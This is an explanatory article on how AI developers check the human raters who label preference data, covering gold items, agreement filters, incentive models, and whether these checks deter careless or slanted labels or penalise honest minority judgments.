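# Quality control of human raters in AI training: does it deter misreporting, and does it penalise honest dissent?

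## How AI developers collect human judgments and check the people who give them

Companies that build AI assistants pay people to read their models' answers and record which answer is better. The companies use those records to train the models further. Developers call these people annotators, labellers, contractors or crowd workers; the word "rater" covers all of them.

Because a trained assistant takes on the raters' preferences, developers check the raters. They slip in questions with known answers, compare raters with one another, have reviewers look over the work, and stop giving work to people who do badly. These checks are meant to prevent misreporting, which is when a rater gives a label other than her considered judgment under the instructions, whether to save effort or to mislead. Researchers disagree about whether the checks deter misreporting and whether they punish careful raters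 whose answers differ from those of most of their colleagues.

### From one comparison to a trained system

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a letter to a landlord who has kept their deposit, and the model produces two drafts. Draft A is courteous, sets out the facts and asks for the money within two weeks. Draft B is short and blunt, and gives the landlord seven days before a court claim. A rater reads both and clicks on A, and this click is called a label.

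*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used such labels to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into six to 36 pairs. It used the pairs from about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that raters would probably prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make it produce answers that the reward model scored higher, with a penalty if it drifted too far from its earlier version.

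The link between clicks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on training with human feedback, traces to a statistics paper of 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the chance of a preference depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two drafts have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks either one is 50%. The chance of picking the higher-scoring draft rises to 73% with a gap of one point and 88% with a gap of two. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice a rater made. If seven raters in ten pick draft A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85. The gap is the same whether the other three had good reasons for choosing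 B or pressed the wrong button.

The formula also means that an unexpected label changes the reward model more than an expected one. The correction from each label is proportional to one minus the probability that the model had given to the chosen answer. If that probability is 88% for A, another vote for A produces a correction proportional to 0.12, while a vote for B produces one proportional to 0.88 in the other direction. With many labels on the same pair, these corrections balance. But Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money, so a bad label usually had no second label on the same pair to offset it. A careless ranking of nine answers could spoil up to 36 comparisons.

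Developers discard some of the information raters give them. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had raters mark how strongly they preferred one answer. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and counted all the others equally. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces comparisons to a chosen and a rejected answer in this way. One rater's slight preference for an answer can therefore count as much as another rater's strong preference.

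### The checks, in the order a rater meets them

Annotation software offers most of the usual checks as ready-made settings. *Quality Control Features*, part of the documentation for one such program, Potato, describes the comparisons the software makes. The thresholds given here are its sample values, and each project sets its own.

Developers first screen raters, often before hiring them, with gold items, which are tasks whose answers researchers fixed in advance. They turn away candidates whose answers match the fixed ones too seldom. They then mix gold items into the paid work. In the sample settings of the program Potato, a gold item appears every 20 items, and after ten gold items the program gives the project's managers a list of raters who got under 70% correct. Raters see none of this unless the managers turn on feedback. Bai and colleagues explain that the intended incentive is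 for raters to change their behaviour to match the gold answers, and for novices to match more experienced raters.

Gold answers need not come from experts. Potato can turn an ordinary item into a gold item once three raters have given it the same label, and it then grades later raters, but not those three, against that label. On such an item the gold check measures agreement with earlier raters, so a fourth rater who reads carefully and disagrees is still marked wrong.

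Attention checks appear during the work and require no judgment. For example, an item may contain the instruction to pick "positive", and the program checks whether the rater did. A project can also have the program fail any answer given in under three seconds, whatever the answer is. The program warns the rater after two failures and blocks her after five.

An agreement threshold requires at least two raters on the same item. Developers measure how often a rater gives the same label as the others, sometimes correcting for chance, and compare the result with a cutoff. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes developers rejecting candidates who agree too little with the researchers and selecting raters with high agreement as "super raters". Low agreement can just as well result from bad instructions. Potato reports agreement for the project as a whole using Krippendorff's alpha,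 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For values between 0.33 and 0.67, its documentation advises managers to review their guidelines rather than look for raters to blame.

In adjudication, a reviewer, such as a senior rater or a member of the developer's staff, compares a rater's label with her own reading of the item. She may do this because two raters disagreed on the item or because she is checking a sample of the work. If she disagrees with the label, she replaces it or sends the item back, and the correction may count against the rater. Commercial vendors sometimes use several layers of review.

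Potato blocks raters whose records are bad enough. A blocked rater receives no more items and cannot lift the block by answering the failed check again. The program keeps her finished labels in the data unless the managers have set it to discard them.

At every stage, the developer compares the rater's label with a fixed answer, an instruction, other people's labels or a reviewer's opinion. A rater misreports when her label differs from what she thinks. None of the five checks measures that difference directly, so developers have to infer it.

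### Four reasons for an unusual label

Return to the two letters, and suppose that nine raters choose the courteous draft and a tenth chooses the blunt one.

A rater who chooses draft B of a tenant's letter to a landlord, when most raters would choose draft A, may have been careless. Late in her shift, she may have stopped reading and clicked whichever draft was on the right. Someone who works like this throughout, at random or by a fixed habit, is a spam rater. The label may instead come from a personal idiosyncrasy, if she read both drafts but picks the shorter answer on any subject. It may also be an honest minority judgment, which is a sincere and careful label that most other raters would not give. For example, she may have rented for twenty years, seen courteous letters go unanswered, and concluded that draft B will get the money back. Finally, she may have slanted the label. In that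 case she thinks draft A is better, but she votes for the tougher letter whenever a landlord is involved because she wants AI systems to take the tenant's side.

Careless and slanted ratings are misreports. Idiosyncratic ratings and minority judgments are both honest, and there is no sharp line between them. For example, a rater's preference for short letters is idiosyncratic if the instructions ask for completeness, but reflects a defensible reading of the task if they ask for whatever a busy person would find most useful.

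All four cases leave the same record in the data, which is that this rater preferred B to A. If the software also stores how long she took, a very short time suggests carelessness, though a practised rater can be quick too. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs more than that one label. The rater's other labels might show a habit, her answer to the same pair on another day might show whether she holds to it, and a written reason might show what she had in mind. A label that matches the majority proves little either, because someone who clicks at random between two drafts picks the more popular one half the time.

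Raters disagree too often for an unusual label to be suspicious by itself. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 33 participants in a graduate computer science course an hour of training, then had them label 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data, with two people labelling each item. The two made the same choice among A, B and "no preference" 59% of the time. The researchers had kept the instructions vague to encourage personal readings, so a developer with a detailed rulebook should expect somewhat higher agreement. The same people also scored each answer separately. The items with strong disagreement in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of about a quarter. This suggests that a developer could not simply remove a fixed set of ambiguous items and treat any remaining disagreement as bad work.

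### False alarm rate and power

A check can flag an honest, careful rater or miss a misreporting one, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. The false alarm rate is the share of honest, careful raters whom the check flags, and the power is the share of misreporting raters whom it flags.

Potato's sample settings include ten gold items and flag any rater who gets fewer than seven correct. If each item has two options and the items are independent, this rule flags 83% of raters who click at random, which is its power against random clicking. Its false alarm rate depends on which items the researchers chose. If the answers are clear enough that a careful person matches 90% of them, the rule flags about 1% of careful raters. If the gold items are ordinary comparisons, a careful person may match the fixed answer only 73% of the time, which is about how often InstructGPT's raters agreed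 with each other. The rule would then flag 27% of careful raters.

The consequences are large when most raters are honest. In a pool of 100 raters, ten of whom click at random, the rule flags eight clickers and one careful rater when it uses the clear items. When it uses the ordinary comparisons, it flags the same eight clickers and about 25 careful raters, so about three in four of those flagged have done nothing wrong.

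Developers therefore have good reason to use easy gold items, but these items cover less of what raters do. A rater who answers the easy items properly and hurries through the contested ones will pass. A check's power also depends on the behaviour it is meant to detect, so high power against random clicking does not show that it would catch a rater who reads every word and misreports on a single subject.

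### How OpenAI and Anthropic screened raters in 2022

To screen candidate raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI had them flag sensitive text and rank model outputs, and Ouyang and colleagues measured how often they agreed with labels from OpenAI's own researchers. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging, 75% on ranking and a score of 6 for the writing, but made the final choice by judgment.

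The level of agreement required of raters was high. In earlier OpenAI work on summaries, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, give or take four points. The tasks differ, but those figures suggest that some of the researchers might not have met the requirement.

The raters who passed the screening agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening, to see whether people who had produced no training data would also like the model. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, and the gap is larger than the margins of error, which are under two points. The researchers did not design this to test screening, and other differences between the groups may explain the gap. But the comparison gives no evidence that screening for agreement selects raters who agree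 more with each other.

The reward model generalised fairly well to new raters. When Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained on four, the model predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the raters it had trained on. But all five groups had passed the same hiring process, so this is weak evidence about people the process rejected. The researchers wrote that the average rater's preference may be the wrong target where raters disagree, and that one might want to give more weight to raters from a minority group when the text affects that group.

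Bai and colleagues at Anthropic spot-checked raters' writing instead of filtering raters on agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. They guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations with the model also judge its answers well. They read dialogues by the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the early data, looking for sophistication and variety, and listed the workers they wanted to keep. They banned a small number for very poor work. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, heavily checked set of labels.

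Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Random choices would agree half the time. The 63% is not directly comparable to InstructGPT's 72.6%, which measures agreement among raters on a different task. On the same sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. Pooling the workers' labels may have averaged out some individual noise, although the researchers suspected that the sample was unlucky.

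Bai and colleagues had also tried having raters review each other's conversations, but this failed. As conversations grew more sophisticated, choosing between the model's answers became harder, and raters who often took up difficult topics received lower agreement scores. A cutoff on those scores would have disproportionately excluded the people doing the most demanding work. Raters' scores as reviewers were no better a guide, since they agreed poorly with the researchers' own spot-checks. Anthropic trained its assistant without sophisticated quality controls, and crowd workers preferred the result to earlier versions. It is unknown how much better the assistant would have been with filtered labels, because the researchers did not train a second model to compare.

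### What developers disclose in 2025 and 2026

Recent documents can give much less detail. Anthropic states in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices. The section on crowd workers is one paragraph long and does not give the number of raters, their agreement rate or how anyone checks the labels.

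Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of such data are NVIDIA's HelpSteer data sets. Lambert has commissioned preference data himself, and his account of how developers buy it draws partly on that experience. A smaller contract, of around $500,000, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that outsiders normally never see. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. He calls the path from instructions to data to the finished model's behaviour largely unaudited.

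*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, suggests a similar pattern across the industry. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new companies and new indicators, some of them on data acquisition, so part of the fall may come from these changes. The average also covers disclosure on many topics besides raters.

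AI models now do part of the judging. Lambert reports that many newer teams skip human preference data and use comparisons made by an AI system, or an existing reward model. Where software can verify an answer, as in mathematics or with an instruction to write in lower case, developers can build preference pairs without a judge by marking the answer that passes as the chosen one. The balance of human and AI judgments in the newest models is not public. Anthropic says it still has people in the process, and Lambert adds that developers now also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

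Researchers often defend the switch to AI judges by citing how well they agree with human raters. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how far assistants support their users' agency, 468 workers from the platform Prolific scored 900 responses, with attention checks in place and about five scores per response. OpenAI's o3 model reached an agreement score (alpha) of 0.583 with the average human score, while individual workers reached 0.320 with the average of the other workers. The researchers took this as support for the AI judge, and they tended to side with it when they reviewed the disagreements. But this measure only captures closeness to the average, so a rater with an honest minority judgment does badly on it even when right. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that language models agreed with one another more than their human raters did, which they read as a possible sign of bias and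 a lack of diversity in the models.

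## The view that checks deter misreporting because raters can lose pay and work

People who expect checks to deter misreporting start from the idea that a developer may be able to make honest work the better choice for raters even if it cannot tell whether a particular label is honest. In their account, a rater weighs the time she would save by clicking without reading against the pay and future work she would lose if a check caught her, and she reads the answers when the expected loss is larger.

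Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, complain that the industry relies on an honour code or on cumbersome checking by experts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the companion paper *How Humans Help LLMs*, predict that without monitoring, human nature will lead raters to save effort by labelling at random. They also attribute poor labels to exhaustion and lack of expertise, and do not assume that raters mean harm.

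The approach has two practical advantages. The developer does not need a correct answer for every comparison, which matters because many comparisons have none. A few checks can also protect a large batch of work, because a rater who cannot tell which items are checks has to treat every item as a possible check.

### When honest work pays better

Suppose a check flags a misreporting rater with probability q_m and an honest, careful rater with probability q_h. Anyone it flags loses an amount L, in pay or in future work. Misreporting brings a gain g, such as the value of the time saved. Honest work then pays better when

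(q_m − q_h) × L > g

Over a whole pool of raters, q_m is the check's power and q_h is its false alarm rate. False alarms are unfair, and the formula shows that they also weaken deterrence. A rater who may well lose her bonus even if she works carefully has less to lose by working carelessly. If a check flags honest and dishonest raters equally often, it deters nobody, however large the penalty.

On a test of ten two-choice gold items with a pass mark of eight, a rater who flips a coin for each answer passes about 5.5% of the time. A careful rater who matches the answer key on 95% of such items passes about 99% of the time, so the coin-flipper is 93 percentage points more likely to fail. If the items are harder and the careful rater matches the key on only 80% of them, she passes about 68% of the time and the difference shrinks to 62 points.

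Suppose a batch of comparisons pays $200 and takes ten hours to do properly, and the rater could earn $15 an hour elsewhere. Clicking at random takes her one hour, so misreporting frees nine hours, worth $135. The developer pays nothing to anyone who fails the test. With the clear items, misreporting raises her expected loss by $187, which is more than she gains, so honest work is the better choice. With the harder items, it raises the loss by only $125, so random clicking pays better. An honest rater given the harder items would also expect only about $136 for her ten hours, less than the $150 she could earn elsewhere, so she has reason to turn the job down.

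The threat of removal increases L only by how much more the job is worth to the rater than her next best option. A rater who has found unusually good work therefore has much more to lose than one who plans to quit after this batch.

How raters are paid affects how much they gain by rushing. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that paying per task rewards rushing, since people earn more by finishing more tasks in the same time. Hourly pay removes much of that reward, although the vendor may still set quotas.

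All this assumes that the misreporting rater treats gold items as she treats the rest, as someone who clicks at random does.

### Effort that the company cannot see

Real raters have more than two options. They can read every answer closely, skim a few, or skim most of them. Liu and colleagues represent this range of effort with a principal-agent model, which economists developed to study employers who cannot observe how hard their employees work.

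The company first announces its terms, which are a base payment, a bonus and a test. The rater sees the terms and chooses a level of care, θ, between 0 and 1. In one version of the model, θ is the share of comparisons that she judges with full attention, and she flips a coin on the others. The company never sees θ, so it looks at her answers on n monitored items and works out which value of θ would make those answers most probable. It pays the bonus if this estimate clears a cutoff.

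The rater's satisfaction is G(pay) − E(θ), where G measures what money is worth to her and E measures the burden of working with care θ. Each extra dollar matters less to her than the last, which makes her averse to risk. Each extra bit of care is more of a burden than the last, so raising θ from 95% to 96% is harder than raising it from 50% to 51%. The company's satisfaction is the value of labels made with care θ, minus what it pays. It must offer terms at least as good as the rater's alternatives and accept that she will choose the θ that suits her best under those terms.

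Liu and colleagues compare the result with an ideal case in which the company could observe θ and dictate it. The company always does worse than in this ideal case because tests involve luck, so a rater who works exactly as hard as the company wants will sometimes fail. Since she dislikes risk, the company has to pay her extra to accept it, and the more her pay depends on luck, the more extra pay she needs.

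### Why extra checks help slowly under pass-or-fail pay

More gold items should reduce the role of luck. If raters never adjusted their behaviour, the chance that a sufficiently careful rater fails would fall exponentially with n, and a modest number of items would nearly eliminate it. But raters do adjust. Here are the chances of passing for three raters, all of whom match the key on 95% of the items they read with care:

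| Rater | Pass mark 8 of 10 | Pass mark 80 of 100 | Pass mark 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful on every item | 99% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| Clicks at random on one item in five | 85% | 96% | 16% |
| Clicks at random on every item | 5.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Skipping the reading on one comparison in five lowers a rater's chance of a bonus by 14 percentage points when the test has ten gold items, but by only about four when it has 100 items and the same 80% pass mark. The longer test almost always catches random clickers, but a competent rater can expect to pass it with room to spare, so she can save effort by skipping some of the reading.

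The company can respond by raising the pass mark to 90, which makes slacking on one item in five very expensive. But this also puts the careful rater closer to the cutoff and raises her chance of failing back to about 1%, the same as with ten items.

Liu and colleagues work out where this ends. Let τ be the cutoff. With many monitored items, the company's estimate of θ is spread around its true value in a bell curve whose width is about 1/√n. If the units are chosen to make the width exactly that, a little extra care raises the rater's expected pay at the rate

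bonus × √n × e^(−n(θ−τ)²/2) / √(2π)

The rater adds care until this gain equals the burden of the extra effort. The factor √n grows with the number of checks while the burden does not, so the exponential factor has to shrink. The gain and the burden balance when n(θ−τ)² is about log n, which puts the rater about √(log n / n) above the cutoff, or √(log n) widths of the bell curve. Her chance of falling below the cutoff through bad luck is then of the order of 1/√(n log n).

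The company's shortfall from the ideal case shrinks at this same rate, and Liu and colleagues prove that no pass-or-fail test can do better in general. If the formula held exactly, increasing the number of monitored items from 100 to 400 would cut the shortfall by 56%, whereas an exponential decline would have made it negligible.

The theorem undermines the hope that a company can get near-perfect incentives by paying for more checks under an all-or-nothing bonus. It does not imply that checks fail, because the shortfall still goes to zero and, at every stage, the bonus keeps the rater at the level of care the company wants.

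### Paying for each successful check

In the companion paper, Liu and colleagues examine a simple alternative: paying in proportion to the share of monitored items that a rater passes. They prove that the shortfall then falls in proportion to 1/n, so going from 100 items to 400 cuts it by 75%, and that no contract can improve on this rate.

The reason is that proportional pay has no cutoff. Under a pass-or-fail bonus, being careful raises expected pay a lot for a rater near the cutoff but hardly at all for one well above it. Under proportional pay, each successful check adds the same amount to any rater's pay, so even a rater who is doing well still has a reason to be careful. Luck also matters less, because one unlucky answer costs her a small part of her pay instead of the whole bonus, and the random variation in an average shrinks as the number of items grows.

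The result holds for any check that a rater passes more often when she takes more care. In the companion paper, the checks are expert audits and repeats of items the rater has already labelled. The number of checks needed also depends on how informative each one is. If the company uses proportional pay and wants raters to be careful on 90% of items, it needs between four and five times as many checks when careful raters pass 80% of them as when they pass 95%.

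Much of this argument assumes that raters dislike risk. Liu and colleagues show that if a rater cared only about her average pay, the number of checks would not matter. The company could monitor a single item and set the reward for passing it high enough to make the desired care worthwhile. Some risk aversion seems a safer assumption for a contractor who pays her rent from this work.

Pass-or-fail pay still has the advantage that a company knows roughly where raters will end up, a little above the cutoff it sets. According to Liu and colleagues, proportional pay gives no such guarantee, and the company has to know more about how burdensome its raters find effort to predict how they will respond. In both papers, misreporting means flipping a coin on items the rater has not bothered to judge, so the theorems cover carelessness but not deliberate slant.

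### Which comparisons make good gold items

On this theory, gold items should have nearly certain answers, because otherwise the company cannot distinguish carelessness from a difference of opinion. Liu and colleagues give the example of two acceptable answers to a question about the history of the bed, where nobody could say which one a careful rater should choose. Gold items should also look like ordinary work, because a rater who can spot them will make an effort only on them. Raters may come to recognise the items if the pool is small.

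Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model to find such items cheaply. For each pair of answers, the model gives a probability p that people would prefer the first. Its certainty is 2 × |p − ½|, which is 0 when p is ½ and 1 when p is 0 or 1. The company ranks its unlabelled comparisons by certainty, takes the top n as gold items, and can have experts discard any bad ones. Liu and colleagues tested the method on six collections of preference data. In most of them, when they looked at the tenth of items with the highest certainty, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. Two other reward models gave similar results. The recorded preferences in one of the six collections came from GPT-4, so the match there isn't evidence that the model predicts people's preferences.

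The two demands conflict, because the items a model finds most obvious are easier than most of the work. In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) measured how well items of different difficulty separate good raters from poor ones. They used 250,000 answers from 3,000 raters on Microsoft's in-house crowdsourcing platform. The answers were to multiple-choice items, many of which were for Microsoft's search engine. They sorted raters into nine equal groups by error rate and items into nine groups by difficulty. On the easiest items, the worst group of raters had an error rate only four percentage points higher than the best group. The gap was 36 points on the middle group of items and 50 points on the hardest.

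These gaps strongly affect who passes a ten-item test with a pass mark of eight. If the best raters made no mistakes on the easiest items, a typical member of the worst group would match the answer key on 96% of those items and pass more than 99% of tests made up of them. On items of medium difficulty, the same rater would match the key at most 64% of the time and pass at most 24% of tests.

The 50-point gap does not show that developers should switch to harder gold items, because part of it may come from honest minority judgments. Abraham and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they counted the majority's answer as correct. This made a hard item one on which raters disagreed, and a bad rater one who often disagreed with the majority. The easy items avoid this problem, and the small gap on them suggests that few raters on the platform were clicking without reading, either because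 its checks had discouraged it or because most raters would have read the items anyway.

### An experiment with 90 raters

Liu and colleagues tried their gold items on 90 Prolific raters. Each rater saw nine questions, seven ordinary comparisons and two checks, and picked the safer of two answers to each. The researchers promised a bonus of half the base payment to anyone who got both checks right, and warned raters that the checks looked similar to the other questions.

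All 90 raters were checked with the same two questions, in one of two forms. For 45 raters, the questions were real gold items, for which a reward model had given the preferred answer a probability above 99.99%. For the other 45, the researchers added a line identifying the question as an attention check and giving the answer to select.

Raters who passed both real gold items were right on 92.2% of the ordinary comparisons, against 81.1% for those who missed at least one, a gap of 11 points. For the attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of seven points. The groups were small, and on a set of seven comparisons 11 points is less than one extra correct answer, so the four-point advantage of the real gold items is suggestive at best.

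The design of the attention check may have contributed to this result. One of the two questions came from someone who wanted to make an ex-partner feel bad about themselves. One answer discouraged this and the other suggested ways to do it. As an attention check, an added line told raters to select the harmful answer, although their task was to pick the safer one. A rater who compared the answers carefully but missed that line would have failed the check, and her good work elsewhere would have raised the failing group's average.

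It is unclear whether the gold items changed anyone's behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest that real gold items influence raters more than attention checks do. But the gap between those who passed and those who failed would appear even if nobody had responded to the bonus, because people who read more carefully do well on both gold items and ordinary ones. The checks could therefore be separating careful raters from careless ones without deterring anyone from misreporting.

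Both groups worked under the same bonus, so the experiment can't show how they compare with raters who had nothing to lose. A test of deterrence would promise half the raters, chosen at random, a bonus for passing, pay the other half the same amount regardless, and compare the average accuracy of everyone in each half. The reported results fit sorting well. Raters who passed the real gold items did slightly better work than those who passed the attention checks, and raters who failed the gold items did slightly worse work than those who failed the attention checks, as would happen if the gold items sorted raters more accurately.

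A developer who stops giving work to raters who fail the checks will raise the average quality of the labels, whether or not the threat of losing work changes anyone's behaviour. But two items are a weak basis for dropping a rater, since someone who clicks at random will pass both one time in four. Liu and colleagues themselves recommend between a few tens and a hundred items.

The accuracy figures also cover only those ordinary comparisons where a reward model was more than 90% confident in the recorded answer, because the researchers needed something to score against. The experiment therefore shows that people who miss obvious items also miss fairly obvious ones, but not whether they judge contested comparisons any worse.

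### Bonuses, warnings and visible gold

Older research on crowdsourcing bears more directly on whether raters respond to money. Hettiachchi and colleagues review it and find mixed results. Early studies reported that higher pay did not improve quality, perhaps because the differences in pay were small or because workers assumed that whatever they were offered was the fair rate. Later studies chose tasks on which extra time and effort improve the work, and found that financial incentives raised quality. Yin and Chen found that very engaged and very disengaged workers hardly responded to pay, while those in between improved. If raters are similar, deterrence works mainly on moderately engaged raters. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Harris in which rewards tied to gold questions made workers more accurate.

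Hettiachchi and colleagues ran experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers drew a box around every face in photographs with one to 14 faces each. The score for each face was the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two covered, with zero for a missed face. With ordinary pay and no gold items, the average score was 73.7 out of 100.

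They then added visible gold. These gold items show the worker the correct boxes next to her own, along with her score, after she submits an answer. About one task in five was visible gold, and the researchers warned workers that they could lose future tasks if their results were poor. The average rose to 75.5. A version that replaced the warning with a bonus for good results scored 74.7, which was not a statistically significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for a view based on what raters can lose, since the threat of losing future work did about as well as extra money.

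The best version scored 79.3. It showed workers a running score and a performance tier, paid bonuses to those in the higher tiers, tested people again after a failure, and blocked those who failed three gold items in a row with a low average. The researchers take this as evidence that clear penalties and rewards encourage better work. But every version with visible gold combined feedback with some consequence, so the experiments cannot show how much of any improvement came from learning and how much from fear of the consequences. Blocking also raises the average by removing weak workers, even if the remaining workers do nothing differently.

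The pattern over time is a better sign of deterrence. When all the gold items came at the start, quality declined as people worked, much as it did without any gold items. When gold items kept appearing, quality held steady. Workers in both versions had received feedback, so early training alone does not seem to explain the difference. Continued checks may have kept people careful, but they also kept reminding people how to do the task. They may also have changed who stayed, because many workers left the versions with visible gold after a few tasks. Hettiachchi and colleagues welcome these departures as a sign that some people quit when they met quality checks, but those who quit may have included people who disliked being tested as well as careless workers.

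The average score fell to 59.5 in a version with a different kind of bonus. Workers received four cents for each photograph and the rest of their pay afterwards, according to how many faces they had boxed correctly. A worker who boxed every face correctly earned as much per face as under ordinary pay. The researchers suspect that people would not put in the work for such a low guaranteed payment, even from a requester with a good reputation. The loss L in the deterrence condition is therefore the loss that raters believe they face, and making more of their pay conditional can worsen their work if they doubt they will receive it.

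Amazon had already screened the workers in these experiments for this type of task, so there were probably few spam raters left to deter. Each face also had a correct box, and the researchers excluded cartoons and statues to avoid unclear cases. The experiments leave open how visible gold should work when the answer key is wrong or an item has several good answers. Many comparisons of AI answers are like this, and visible gold would then show raters which answer the developer prefers as well as how carefully they had worked.

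## The view that agreement filters punish honest dissent

Gold items and bonuses work best where answers are clear, but much of what raters judge has no clear answer. Many researchers who study the labelling of hate speech, emotion and meaning think some of the usual checks do harm in those cases. They say careful people often give different labels because a text supports several readings, or because they know and value different things. A developer can learn from those differences, but if it scores raters by how often they match one another, it counts the differences as mistakes and takes work away from the raters who disagreed.

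### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015) gave an early statement of this view in *Truth Is a Lie*. They disputed what they called seven myths of human labelling, including the beliefs that every example has one correct reading, that disagreement is bad, and that detailed guidelines help. Their evidence came from raters who read medical sentences with two marked terms and chose the relation each sentence expressed, such as "treats", "causes" or "side effect". For a sentence reporting signs of a fibrosis in kidney patients who had received gadolinium agents, some raters chose "causes" and others "side effect". The medical vocabulary defines the two relations differently, but neither experts nor lay raters could tell which one a sentence expressed.

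Disagreement also varied from sentence to sentence, for good reason. One sentence called antibiotics the first line of treatment for typhus, and every rater chose "treats". Another explained that, with antibiotics in short supply, the insects that carry typhus had to be controlled with DDT. This implies that antibiotics work against typhus without stating it, and raters split between "treats" and "prevents". A developer who kept only the most common label for each sentence would lose the distinction between a clear statement and an implied one.

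A developer needs many raters on each item to see such differences. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of labels stabilised at about 15 raters per sentence, while in standard practice a single person labels more than 90% of examples. OpenAI followed this practice for InstructGPT, collecting one label per comparison.

Stricter guidelines can hide disagreement without resolving it. Aroyo and Welty describe a labelling project whose rules told raters to assume that geographic relations never change. One sentence said that Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital. Under the rules, raters had to label her as being in the capital, although on one clear reading she had left it. Raters who follow such a rule agree with one another, but some give an answer they do not believe.

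Aroyo and Welty did not find that experts made a better standard than the crowd. Their medical experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences, and by the paper's measure the experts' labels were 79% accurate, against 81% for the crowd's. The experts tended to mark relations they knew to be true even where the sentence did not express them. If a developer had used their labels as gold answers, a lay rater who followed the instructions and read the sentences literally would have failed some items.

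Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, whether they come from an ambiguous item, an unsure rater, a real difference of opinion or several correct answers. An honest minority judgment is one example. Plank distinguishes this variation from errors such as slips of attention, and avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that two labels cannot both hold. She cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data on whether one sentence follows from another. She also admits that researchers have largely overlooked how to tell errors from variation, a distinction that agreement filters depend on.

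### Cohen's kappa, a dissenter and a clicker

Suppose raters mark each of 100 replies from an assistant as safe or unsafe, and the majority calls 80 of them safe. One rater reads every reply and applies a stricter standard. She calls 30 of those 80 unsafe and agrees with the majority on everything else, so she matches the majority on 70% of the replies. Another rater clicks "safe" every time without reading and matches the majority on 80%. A developer who ranked the two by raw agreement would rank the second rater higher.

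Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share that would match if the rater gave each label as often as she does now but without looking at the replies. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The dissenter calls half of the replies unsafe, so her p_e is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and her kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The clicker's p_e is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, the same as his observed agreement, so his kappa is 0. The table adds two more careless raters.

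| Rater | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest dissenter | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Always clicks "safe" | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Flips a coin on every reply | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Shares the majority's view but flips a coin on half the replies | 75% | 59% | 0.39 |

Kappa corrects the ranking by placing the clicker last, but it gives the dissenter almost the same score as a rater who skips half the reading. Any cutoff strict enough to remove that rater comes close to removing the dissenter too, and a slightly stricter one removes both.

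A developer could tell these two raters apart by looking at their individual labels, which kappa reduces to a single number. In all 30 of the dissenter's disagreements with the majority, the majority called the reply safe and the dissenter called it unsafe. The half-careless rater would call about 20 safe replies unsafe and about five unsafe replies safe. But the labels would not show that the dissenter was honest, since a rater who slanted her labels towards "unsafe" could produce the same record.

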